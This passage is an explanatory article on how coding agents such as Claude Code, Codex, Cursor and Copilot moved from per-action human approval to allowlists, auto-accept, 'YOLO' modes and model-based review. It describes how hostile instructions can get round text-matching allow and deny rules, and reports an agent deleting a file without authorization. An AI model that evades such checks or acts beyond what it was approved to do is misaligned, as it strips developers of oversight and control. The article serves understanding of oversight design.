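# The erosion of per-action human approval in coding and computer-use agents

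## What an approval prompt does

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions through software and using the results to choose its next action. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Computer-use agents operate a browser or desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Developers have taken up coding agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026.

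An approval prompt shows a person an agent's proposed action and waits for an answer. Under per-action approval, the agent cannot run any action until the person approves it, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. Early coding agents worked roughly this way. Their makers then let users exempt some commands, approve whole classes of action in advance or turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions now start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. What users lose through these changes depends on the purpose the prompts served.

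### The agent's cycle

A language model by itself produces only text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. The two work in a cycle:

1. The program sends the model the person's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a shell command.
2. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its inputs.
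3. The program compares the tool call with its permission rules. It then runs the call, refuses it, or shows the person an approval prompt and waits.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation. The result may be a command's output, a file's contents or a message that the person said no.
5. The program sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

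In the research prototype that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes, the agent loop is only 18 lines of code. The loop can repeat many times for one request. Bolin (2026) writes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of how Codex works, that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the person.

The program issues the approval prompt at step 3. The model can request a command but cannot run one. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. If a developer writes "never push to the main branch" in the project's instruction file, the instruction influences what the model attempts but not what the program allows. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls such an instruction a preference and a permission rule a control. The difference matters most when the model has gone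 wrong, for instance because a web page it read contained hostile instructions, since the program still checks the call.

Claude Code first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow the action without one, and the first match decides. A rule denying every `aws` command therefore overrides a narrower rule that allows `aws s3 ls`. If no rule matches, the session's permission mode determines whether the call runs or waits for approval. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes the user prompt as the last of three layers in Claude Code, after fixed pattern checks and a model that rates the risk. Codex has a further layer, a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

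When the agent wants to run a project's tests, Claude Code displays a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test` and up to four answers. The person can say yes, say yes and stop further questions about that command, say yes and switch to the mode in which a model does the reviewing, or say no. The second and third answers make later prompts rarer. The text of the command reveals little about what the tests will do.

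Earlier programming assistants did not need approval prompts. A code-completion tool suggests a few lines at the cursor, which have no effect until the programmer accepts them into the file and then runs the program. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) identifies access to tools as a key difference between agents and those assistants, and lists permission for sensitive tool calls as an optional step in the agent's cycle. A setting can remove approval because an agent works without it, whereas a completion tool that skipped the programmer's acceptance would have been a different product.

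### A failing test under four arrangements

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project and send the fix to the team's shared repository. The test fails because the due date on an invoice comes out a day early. This is a somewhat longer version of the example in Anthropic's documentation, and it might take ten tool calls.

How many of the ten actions interrupt the developer depends on how approval is set up. Strict per-action approval would require a prompt before each one, but products are looser than that. In Claude Code's strictest setting, Manual mode, the agent reads and searches files without asking, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, and the table follows that rule. An allowlist contains actions that run without a prompt; its only entry here is `npm test`. An auto-accept mode approves a class of actions in advance, in this case file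 edits inside the project, and the developer keeps the allowlist alongside it. In a fully permissive mode, no action waits for approval, apart from a few exceptions listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, none of which arise in this task.

| Tool call | Per-action approval | Allowlist | Auto-accept of edits, with allowlist | Fully permissive mode |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1. Run `npm test`; one test fails | prompt | runs | runs | runs |
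| 2. Search the project for the due-date code | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| 3. Read `invoice.js` | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| 4. Edit `invoice.js` | prompt | prompt | runs | runs |
| 5. Run `npm test`; the test still fails | prompt | runs | runs | runs |
| 6. Run `npm install luxon` to add a date library | prompt | prompt | prompt | runs |
| 7. Edit `invoice.js` to use the library | prompt | prompt | runs | runs |
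| 8. Run `npm test`; the test passes | prompt | runs | runs | runs |
| 9. Record the change with `git commit` | prompt | prompt | prompt | runs |
| 10. Send it to the shared repository with `git push` | prompt | prompt | prompt | runs |
| **Prompts** | **8** | **5** | **3** | **0** |

Each exemption looks modest, but they interact. A test command executes whatever code the project contains, so when edits and tests are both exempt, call 8 runs code that the agent wrote at call 7 and that nobody has looked at.

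### Four jobs

Laws and policies often require a human in an automated process without giving a reason. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine possible reasons in *Humans in the Loop* and argue that nobody can judge whether the human improves matters without knowing the human's purpose. It helps to separate four purposes of approval prompts, because a prompt can serve one well and another hardly at all.

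The most obvious function of an approval prompt is to stop a harmful action, and for some actions there is no later chance to do so. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a careful review of that code will miss the harm.

The harm from a missed prompt depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the developer can reverse the edits at calls 4 and 7. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this protection does not extend to databases, deployments and other remote systems. The commit at call 9 stays on the developer's machine, where git can reverse it. The push at call 10 sends the change to a server, where colleagues may copy it within minutes or an automatic deployment may start. Installing the library is only partly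 reversible. The developer can delete the package, but packages can run their own scripts during installation, and deleting the files does not retrieve any data a script has sent out.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These answers are consistent because read-only access leaves files unchanged but can still expose secrets, which can't be undone.

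Developers more often step in to correct a harmless mistake than to stop a dangerous action. Among the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. These figures don't measure how serious each problem was, and destructive commands may be rarer but do more harm. Still, they suggest that much of day-to-day supervision consists of correcting mistaken plans.

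Call 6, which installs a date library, is an example. The installation will probably do no damage, but it is more than a date that is off by one should need. In Claude Code, the developer can answer no and add a comment, perhaps "use the built-in date functions in UTC", which the program passes to the model as the reason for the refusal. If the developer answers no without a comment, the work stops. According to Anthropic, when a rule or another automatic check blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach. Here, that could mean a different date library. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an entire approach.

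It is also hard to judge a plan from a prompt about a single command. By call 6 the agent has settled on its approach, and the developer has to infer it from one line of text. Some products ask earlier. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin seeks approval once for its plan and again for the finished change. Reviewing a plan once is a better way to correct the agent than reviewing eight commands, but the developer can't tell from the plan that one of the commands will turn out to be dangerous.

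Prompts also keep the person informed. Salerno and colleagues found that people who work with agents build their understanding from what they can observe. Of their respondents, 73.9% go through the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% check its logs or reasoning, and 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they reported. The agent does not have to wait for approval to keep people informed, because a running display or a log gives the same information and more. The pause adds an occasion to look, which is worth less as prompts multiply and attention falls. But a log helps only those who keep and read one, and 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

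The remaining function of an approval prompt is to make someone accountable. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites IBM's statement that human-in-the-loop design helps ensure that "an actual person is accountable" for what an AI system does. A prompt serves this function even if it serves none of the others. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with the providers' user contracts. One control it examines, on the code-hosting site GitHub, holds back automated workflows on an agent's proposed change until someone with the right permissions clicks a button. The paper says this control "compels a click, not a demonstrated judgement". The stored approval does not show what the person understood, but the providers' terms leave the user responsible for the output.

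Farrag and Saber studied approvals in shared repositories, which leave more of a record than a yes typed into a terminal. Both kinds of approval have the same weakness, which they connect to what the researcher Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human operator gets the blame despite having had little real control. Crootof and colleagues describe a case from outside software, a 2017 collision between a US Navy destroyer and another vessel in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's displays had indicated which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide.

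### In the loop and on the loop

A person can still oversee an agent that acts without approval prompts. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. In every Claude Code mode, the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress, and a typed correction reaches the model before its next step. Many developers already work this way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. The same person can be in the loop for some actions in a task and on the loop for others. Under auto-accept with the allowlist, the developer repairing the invoice test is in the loop for the installation, the commit and the push, and on the loop for everything else.

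Watching the agent work can replace much of what approval prompts do. It works well for correcting a wrong approach, which usually becomes apparent over several calls, because the developer can undo the edits made in the meantime. It works badly for quick, irreversible actions. A test suite may run for minutes, long enough for someone to notice and press Escape, but a push often finishes in a second or two. Such an action has to be checked before it runs, by a person or by another mechanism that can block it.

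The person on the loop also needs to be able to see what the agents are doing. Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to subordinate agents that run in parallel, and one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what those subordinates are doing or what instructions they are following.

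## From approving every command to allowlists

### Agents that stopped at every step

Auto-GPT came close to strict per-action approval. According to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?*, a developer called Significant Gravitas posted the program on GitHub on March 30, 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose each action toward a goal the user had set. In the instructions its developers published that spring, the program stops at each action, and the user types `y` to authorize it, `n` to exit, or a comment for the model to take into account. The instructions list no exemption for harmless actions such as a web search.

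Auto-GPT gave users two ways to approve commands less often. Typing `y -N` authorized the next N commands in a row. Someone who typed `y -5` was mostly approving commands that did not exist yet, because the model chose each one only after receiving the result of the previous one. The other way was continuous mode, which ran the agent without authorization until the user pressed Ctrl+C. The developers marked it with a skull, called it "potentially dangerous" and warned that the agent might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". An early forum post, *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, quotes the warning and adds sarcastically, "Super safe and super good." A later AutoGPT user guide repeats the warning and lists a cap on the number of continuous steps.

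Open Interpreter, another early open-source agent, writes Python code to answer a request, asks the user for permission to run it, and then executes it directly on the user's computer (Willison 2024, *open-interpreter*). Its developers call this confirmation "a simple measure that can prevent a lot of accidents", but users can turn it off with the `--auto-run` flag. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* describes an experimental setting that disables automatic running.

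A block of code is more work to read than a command such as `npm test`, but it shows more of what will happen. Code is also hard to exempt from approval, because the next block will be different. Commands repeat, so a programmer who has approved `npm test` six times in an afternoon has an obvious command to exempt.

So users could switch approval off from the first months of these agents. Later products changed the default setting and the range of options between prompting for every action and never prompting. The allowlist was an important intermediate option. It exempts a kind of action from approval, whereas `y -5` exempts a set number of actions.

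### What runs without a question

Current tools have some built-in exemptions from approval. Claude Code treats a fixed set of shell commands as read-only and normally runs them without a prompt, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and the forms of `git` that only display information. Users cannot edit the set, but they can add a rule that requires a prompt for a command in it. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, exempts more. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent can read files, search code and change most files in the project without approval, while terminal commands need approval by default.

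The built-in exemptions from approval have not always protected secrets that reading can expose. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project without approval. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the setting that requires approval for these reads dates from October 2026.

It is also hard to tell whether a command only reads. Claude Code counts `find`, which searches for files, as read-only, but certain options make `find` delete the files it finds. Claude Code therefore checks the options and asks for approval if one of these is present. It also asks when it cannot fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

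### Matching a rule to a command

For other commands, the program compares the text of the command with the user's rules. In Claude Code, an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. For the developer with the failing invoice test, small differences in an allow rule would have large effects:

| Allow rule | What runs without a prompt | What still needs one |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `npm test` | that exact command | `npm test invoice` |
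| `npm test *` | `npm test`, alone or followed by anything | `npm install luxon` |
| `npm *` | every `npm` command, including `npm install` and `npm publish` | `git push` |

Going from the second rule to the third removes one word and lets the agent install software and publish packages.

The Codex format is less flexible. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a command into a list of words, and a rule matches if the command begins with the rule's words in the same order. A rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. The check is sensible because people misjudge what their entries cover. In *Allowlist ignored [not reproduced]*, a Cursor user reports that a Python command ran automatically, although the user had understood allowlist entries to work as prefixes. The user could not reproduce the problem, so the report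 is better evidence of confusion than of a fault.

Codex normally confines commands to a sandbox, but a command that matches an allow rule skips both the sandbox and the approval prompt.

A shell line can contain several commands. Claude Code and Codex split such lines and check each command, so permission for `git status` does not extend to a second command joined to it. Codex splits only simple lines. If a line contains variables, wildcards or redirected output, Codex treats it as one command, and a rule that allows one of the commands inside does not approve the whole line.

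Rules can also conflict. Suppose a developer allows all `git` commands but wants a prompt before `git push`. Claude Code prompts before the push because it checks required prompts before permissions. Codex also prompts, because it applies the most restrictive matching rule. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers Docker's own agent software, gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so the broad permission applies first and the push goes ahead without a prompt. A developer who moved these rules from Claude Code or Codex to Docker's agent would lose the checkpoint that mattered most in the invoice task, without seeing an error message.

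The stricter order does not allow exceptions, so a Claude Code user who requires a prompt for every `git` command cannot then exempt `git commit`. The user can instead write narrow permissions and leave everything else to the default, which in Manual mode is to ask.

### Whose rules they are

A permission can apply to one session, one project, all of a user's projects or a whole organization. Developers can store Claude Code's rules in a project's repository to share them with everyone who works on it. This saves effort within a team, but a repository downloaded from a stranger may already contain permissions. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. Rules that deny an action or require a prompt take effect immediately, because they can only restrict what the agent does. Codex loads a project's rules only after the user has trusted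 the project's configuration.

Organizations need rules that employees cannot undo. In Claude Code, a denial at any level overrides a permission at every other level, so users cannot allow what an administrator has denied. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* recommends such denials for paths that the agent should never touch. Administrators can also make their settings the only source of permission rules, so users' allowlists have no effect. Codex also lets administrators impose restrictive rules, and Cursor lets them decide which approval modes are available to users.

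### The "always allow" button

Users can write all these rules by hand in a settings file, but the approval prompt offers a quicker way. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, one option is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".

The developer who picks that answer has judged one command at one moment, but Claude Code saves a broader rule. The asterisk extends it to `npm test` followed by anything else. The rule also applies in future sessions and anywhere in the repository, including other working copies of it. Codex stores the equivalent rule in the user's personal configuration, so the permission also applies in other projects.

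The gap widens over time. In the invoice project, the developer might permanently approve `npm test` when colleagues had written every test. A month later, the agent may have rewritten half of them, and the permission still applies. The original decision was reasonable, but it depended on who had written the tests, and the rule doesn't include that condition.

The prompt also comes at a bad time for making this choice. The agent has stopped, and the developer wants the test result, which either approval would deliver. If the developer approves the command only once, the same prompt will interrupt them again in a few minutes. Approving it permanently avoids that interruption but slightly increases risk later. Someone who wanted to decide carefully what an agent may always do would be unlikely to do it in the middle of a repair, one command at a time.

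When Claude Code asks for approval, a developer can save a rule that allows matching actions in future, but a refusal applies only to the current action. Answering prompts can therefore only reduce how often later ones appear. A developer who refuses the same command ten times will still be asked the eleventh time, unless they add a rule denying it in the settings.

Nothing comparable prompts users to remove permissions. A missing permission interrupts the user and reminds them that the list could be longer, but one that is no longer needed draws no attention until something goes wrong. Claude Code has a screen that lists every rule and the file it comes from, and deleting a rule there takes effect from the next tool call, but users have to think of opening it. Anthropic describes saved approvals for shell commands as permanent, so they do not expire on their own.

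There is indirect evidence that saved permissions grow too broad. *Auto Mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Qwen Code, lists allow rules that the program sets aside when a model takes over reviewing the agent's actions. They include permission for every shell command and for anything run through Python, either of which would let the agent execute arbitrary code without review. The developers evidently expected to find such rules in users' settings, though the feature does not show how common they are.

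Developers have limited lasting approvals in several ways. Claude Code offers lasting approval only when the prompt can display everything it would allow. Approvals of file edits expire at the end of the session. When a user gives lasting approval to a line of several commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five, rather than one rule for the whole line. Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, advises users to limit tool approvals to a session. Users then don't have to remove old approvals themselves, but they have to approve the same actions again in each new session, which allowlists were meant to avoid.

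Codex may suggest the rule when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully before they accept it. Users don't have to write the pattern themselves, but the tool they are supervising proposes its own exemption, and they have to notice if the prefix is a word too short and would allow more commands than they intend.

*Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, describes a prompt that went further, widening the agent's permissions unless the user opted out. The user had chosen to work with an allowlist. When the agent asked to run a command, the prompt included a box labeled "Enable Auto-review" that was already checked. Unless the user unchecked it, approving the command also switched the agent to a mode in which a model reviews actions. This is one person's account.

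### Why a name does not settle an effect

Even with better-designed buttons, an allowlist rule would still match a command by its name, while the person who wrote the rule cares about what the command does.

The effect of many ordinary commands, like `npm test`, depends on files that the command does not show. When an agent installs a project's dependencies, both the list of packages and the packages themselves may have changed since the last install. On March 24, 2026, Willison pointed out that the default allowlist in Claude Code's new auto mode included the standard command for installing a Python project's requirements. A supply-chain attack involving LiteLLM, a Python package, had occurred that morning. If a project did not specify exact versions of its dependencies, the same command could be safe one day and install malicious code the next.

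What a command does can also depend on circumstances outside it. `git push` may send a draft to a private branch or trigger a product release to customers, depending on the project's configuration and the developer's current branch. Some programs also exist to run other programs, so an allowlist entry for an interpreter such as Python in practice permits anything the agent can write in Python.

A permission may cover effects that its author never considered. Prohibitions have the opposite weakness and may miss effects that their authors wanted to stop, because computers usually offer more than one way to produce the same result. Anthropic states that a rule to deny a command, or to ask before running it, covers the command as Claude usually writes it and "isn't a security boundary around the program". An earlier version of Cursor's *Agent Security* stated that the company offered an allowlist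 but did "not consider it to be a security control". The current version describes all of Cursor's approval modes as best-effort guardrails.

Allowlists are still useful despite these disclaimers. When a well-behaved agent makes a mistake, it will usually write the command in the ordinary way, and a text rule will catch it. The rules are also predictable, and Cursor recommends its allowlist mode to people who want "deterministic behavior with a small set of trusted repeat actions". Allowlists offer much less protection when an agent is following hostile instructions from a web page or a file, since whoever wrote those instructions may have designed them to get around the rules.

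### Cursor's denylist

A denylist reverses the default by letting every command run except those it names, so its author has to foresee every dangerous command. If a command comes up that nobody thought of, a denylist lets it run, whereas an allowlist makes the agent stop and ask, which delays the developer by a few seconds.

Cursor once let users run commands automatically, except for those on a denylist. The security company Backslash Security argued that the denylist was close to useless against simple manipulation, and says Cursor removed it because of its findings. Cursor's *Changelog* does not mention the company, and its entry for version 1.3 lists "improved security by removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run". The change dates from the summer of 2025. In the forum thread *Executes commands without permission*, a user called positron complained that the agent in a July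 23 build had deleted a file without authorization, and a reply mentioned that the denylist would soon be removed.

Claude Code and Codex still have rules that forbid commands. This is consistent with Cursor's decision, because such rules are a useful addition when the agent asks for approval by default but a weak defense when it runs commands by default. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a forbidden command that evades its rule generally still triggers a prompt. In Cursor's automatic mode, a command that evaded the denylist ran without one.

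A prohibition is also harder to get around when it covers a whole tool. If a Claude Code user denies the shell tool outright, the program removes it from the tools the model can call, so the block does not depend on how a command is worded. AutoGPT's later guide describes a similar setting, which can disable the agent's ability to execute Python. Such prohibitions also block harmless uses of the tool. Cursor kept some protection of this broader kind after dropping its denylist, including a setting that prevents the agent from deleting files automatically.

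Cursor also demoted its allowlist and later restored it. In *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, a user of a build from October 31, 2025, could no longer find the list and reported that Cursor was unusable without it. A reply explained that it had moved behind a setting called Legacy Terminal Tool. By the following spring, the allowlist was again one of the main modes. On May 22, 2026, Cursor deprecated the stricter "Ask Every Time" option and closed it to new users, who can get the same behavior by choosing the allowlist and leaving it empty. A week later, Cursor's recommended default became a mode in which a model reviews the riskier actions.

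## Auto-accept and fully permissive modes

An allowlist exempts actions from approval one pattern at a time. Starting in December 2024, makers of coding agents added single settings that exempt a whole class of actions, or every action. At first users had to turn these settings on. By the autumn of 2026, Codex, Cursor, and Claude Code on most plans let new users' agents edit files and run many commands by default without asking for approval.

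### The first off switches

Cursor introduced "Yolo Mode" (for "you only live once") on December 17, 2024. The changelog entry is one line: "With Yolo Mode, the agent can auto-run terminal commands". It has no warning, whereas Auto-GPT's developers had marked their continuous mode with a skull. The entry doesn't explain why Cursor added the mode, but other changes in the same release suggest a reason. Cursor's agent could now tell whether a command had succeeded and read automatic reports of errors in its code, so it could correct a mistake and try again by itself if it didn't have to wait for approval before each attempt.

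Cursor's Yolo Mode covered commands. File edits did not need a separate mode, because the agent makes them directly and the user accepts or rejects the highlighted changes afterward. Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported this behavior as a fault in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode*, and a reply explained that the "Auto-Run" setting applies only to terminal commands and calls to external tools.

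Cursor soon dropped the name "YOLO mode". A reply of June 8, 2025, in the forum thread *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?* told users to look for "auto-run mode" instead. The fully permissive version is now called Run Everything. Cursor did not recommend it in one version of its documentation and told users never to use it in a later version. Cursor now offers the mode, on its page about run modes, to people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts".

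Claude Code came next, according to Docker's *YOLO Mode*. Anthropic put a warning in the name of the startup option, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the option as "unsafe in most situations". By default, Claude Code still asked before running a command or changing a file. Its accept-edits mode stops asking about changes to the project's files but still asks about most commands.

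### How the Codex default changed

OpenAI released Codex as a command-line agent in April 2025 with three approval levels. The early instructions, preserved in someone's copy of the project, list the strictest level, Suggest, as the default. At that level, Codex could read project files freely but needed approval to make any edit or run any other command. Auto Edit removed the approval requirement for edits. Full Auto also removed it for commands, and an OpenAI help page recommended that level for longer tasks "while you grab a coffee".

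OpenAI justified Full Auto by pointing to the sandbox, where commands would run without network access and could write only to the project folder and a few temporary locations. On a Mac, Codex enforced these limits through the operating system. On Linux, OpenAI acknowledged in the same instructions, there was "no sandboxing by default", and it recommended running Codex in a Docker container. A Linux user who ran Full Auto without a container had neither the approval prompts nor the sandbox meant to replace them. Codex also warned users who chose either of the looser levels in a folder that git did not track, where bad edits would be harder to reverse.

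Within months, OpenAI changed the default to a setting called Auto. Its *Sandbox & approvals* (2025, version dated August 27) describes Auto as "a powerful default for how Codex works on your computer".

| Action | Default at launch (Suggest) | Default by August 2025 (Auto) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Read a file in the project | runs | runs |
| Edit a file in the project | prompt | runs |
| Run a command inside the project, offline | prompt | runs |
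| Edit files elsewhere or use the network | prompt | prompt |

For the invoice repair, Auto prompts the developer three times. Installing the date library and pushing the change need approval because they use the network. The commit needs approval because, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox makes the folder where git keeps its records read-only. Auto-accept of edits with an allowlist also takes three prompts, but with Auto the developer doesn't have to choose a mode or write a rule. Codex still suggests starting in the stricter read-only mode for folders without version control.

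The names changed along with the default. Full Auto disappeared from the list of levels, and `--full-auto` became shorthand for a preset that kept the sandbox and some of the prompts. OpenAI has since deprecated it for unattended runs. The setting that removes both the sandbox and the prompts is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which OpenAI marks "not recommended" and which has the alias `--yolo`. Such names don't reliably indicate what a setting does. Docker, for example, lists `--full-auto` among the equivalents of Claude Code's dangerous option, though by OpenAI's description it was much more restrictive.

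### Copilot's late warning

Version 1.99 of Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, the March 2025 release, added an experimental setting that approved every tool call by GitHub's Copilot agent. That June, a user told Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, that clicking "Continue" had become like a full-time job. Dohmke's answer was to turn the setting on, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025).

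Three months later Microsoft was trying to get people to turn it off. The company wrote in its September 11 release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), that users had been enabling it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wanted to exempt certain terminal commands and mistakenly thought they had to approve everything first.

Microsoft added what it called a "deservedly scary-looking warning" the first time a user turned on the setting that disables approval. It also renamed the setting and deliberately did not carry over old choices, so users who had turned approval off saw prompts again until they retook that step. This is one of the few times a maker has restored prompts for existing users. The same release required confirmation before the agent edited sensitive files, such as configuration files and anything outside the project, and added a warning when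 a command fetched content from the internet.

This restraint ended on March 6, 2026, when GitHub announced that users could turn on global approval by typing `/autoApprove` or `/yolo` in the chat, and suggested combining it with a sandbox for terminal commands. A menu with three approval levels followed three days later, and Visual Studio Magazine tried it out in *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026). Default Approvals follows the user's settings and shows confirmation dialogs. Bypass Approvals skips the dialogs. Autopilot also skips them and keeps the agent working until the task appears to be finished, which gives the user one less occasion to check on it.

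Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124*, released on June 10, 2026, announced that Autopilot was "now enabled by default". Microsoft probably meant only that the menu now offers Autopilot to everyone, not that every new chat runs without approval, because a separate setting controls the level at which a new chat starts. An optional addition has a small model read the conversation and decide whether the task is done, with a limit of three rounds before the agent stops.

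Google's tools have similar options. Docker reports that users of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, can turn this on by starting it with `--yolo` or pressing Ctrl+Y during a session. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that the setting in Google's editor extension is called `agentYoloMode`, and quotes Google's advice to "be extremely careful where and when you auto-approve changes". In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), a user of Google's Antigravity editor was still getting confirmation dialogs after choosing the most permissive settings and installing an extension named "antigravity-auto-accept". The user asked Google for an equivalent of Claude Code's dangerous option. A later post in the thread attributed the dialogs to a bug.

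### Model review as the default

Until 2026, users usually had to choose between frequent approval prompts and almost none. That spring, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each introduced a mode in which a model reviews the riskier actions.

Anthropic released its version, auto mode, as a preview in the last week of March, and its *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) presents the mode as a "middle ground". OpenAI followed in April. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argued that "approval friction harms security" because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they do not understand. Cursor released its mode on May 29 and immediately made it the default for new users. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* promises longer work "with fewer approval prompts and safer execution".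 In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argued, much as OpenAI had, that people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

Anthropic waited longer, announcing on August 7, 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. It described the mode as balancing "users' desire not to be interrupted" against the need to prevent harmful actions. It also had a product reason, since auto mode makes models built for long tasks "more practical to leave running for hours". Anthropic found that in organizations that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more proposed code changes, though people who choose such a mode may already have been more productive. In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

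The effect of these changes depends on the mode a person used before. A model now decides for people who used to answer every prompt, while people who ran Claude Code with no checks gain a reviewer. Users who had picked a mode on purpose may feel that the company has overruled them, and some Cursor users say it has. One user reports changing the mode back to the allowlist in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* at least ten times after it reverted to Auto-review, and could not say what caused the change.

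### What administrators can take back

Companies that deploy these agents have more control over the modes than individual users do. In Visual Studio Code, an organization can forbid automatic approval of terminal commands and control whether its developers see or use Autopilot. On August 28, 2026, GitHub extended control over permission modes to Copilot in JetBrains code editors. Codex administrators can restrict which reviewers, human or automated, handle approval requests. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it left the mode off in its desktop app, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* gave administrators the setting to disable it elsewhere.

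Administrators can also limit Cursor's modes, sometimes unintentionally. Auto-review requires Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, to be on the company's list of permitted models. If an administrator blocks that model, Auto-review can disappear from the settings even though the team's policy allows it, and developers have to use an allowlist instead.

Anthropic reports that Garner Health used the same powers for the opposite purpose, making auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic kept auto mode optional at first for its Enterprise customers so that administrators could review the change, and planned to make it the default later.

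A few actions need approval whatever mode the user has chosen. Snowflake exempts some tools, including one that runs code in a browser, from automatic approval regardless of the user's mode or the administrator's policy. Codex always requires approval for a call to an external tool if the tool's description marks the call as destructive. This safeguard depends on the tool's developer labeling it honestly.

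### Work that nobody is watching

Per-action approval works only if someone is there to answer. An agent that reaches a prompt ten minutes into an overnight task will wait there until morning. Snowflake still recommends keeping prompts on for scheduled overnight tasks, because it considers a stalled task safer than "auto-approving a runaway agent". To avoid the stall, it suggests running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs go ahead without prompts. This is sensible, but it means the user approves a list of tools rather than each action, before anyone knows what the agent will do with those tools.

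Agents also run in automated pipelines, for instance to update a changelog at each release. No one is there to answer a prompt, so the program has to allow or refuse each action itself. Turning off prompts need not mean allowing everything. A user can set Codex never to ask for approval and run it in a read-only sandbox, where it can read files but any attempt to do more fails. Although no human reviews its actions, this agent is more tightly confined than one whose user approves whatever it requests.

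Running several agents at once creates a different difficulty. In September 2025, Microsoft expanded Visual Studio Code's view for managing multiple sessions. Two versions later, Microsoft's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) introduced "Agent HQ", where developers can start, monitor and review local and remote sessions from both Copilot and Codex. Since June 2026, developers have been able to send a request to the background and immediately start writing the next one.

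Suppose a developer runs five agents and each needs approval every three minutes. A prompt arrives every 36 seconds on average. If reading one properly takes 20 seconds, the developer spends more than half their time answering prompts, and with ten agents the prompts would arrive faster than the developer could read them. Twenty seconds is probably too low, because the developer first has to remember what that agent was doing.

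Exempting the harmless majority of actions from approval can still leave many interruptions. In a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone. Many of these were mundane, and they write that a "personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission to contact google.com.

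Cloud agents work on a separate computer, which protects the developer's own files better than an approval prompt does. Cursor gives each cloud agent a dedicated machine, and the agent never asks for approval. Codex's cloud version runs in a container that OpenAI manages. Before the agent starts work, OpenAI removes any passwords and keys that the setup needed and, by default, cuts off internet access. A separate computer doesn't help when the agent misunderstands the task, and the developer may not discover the mistake until the work is finished.

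### How often people turn prompts off

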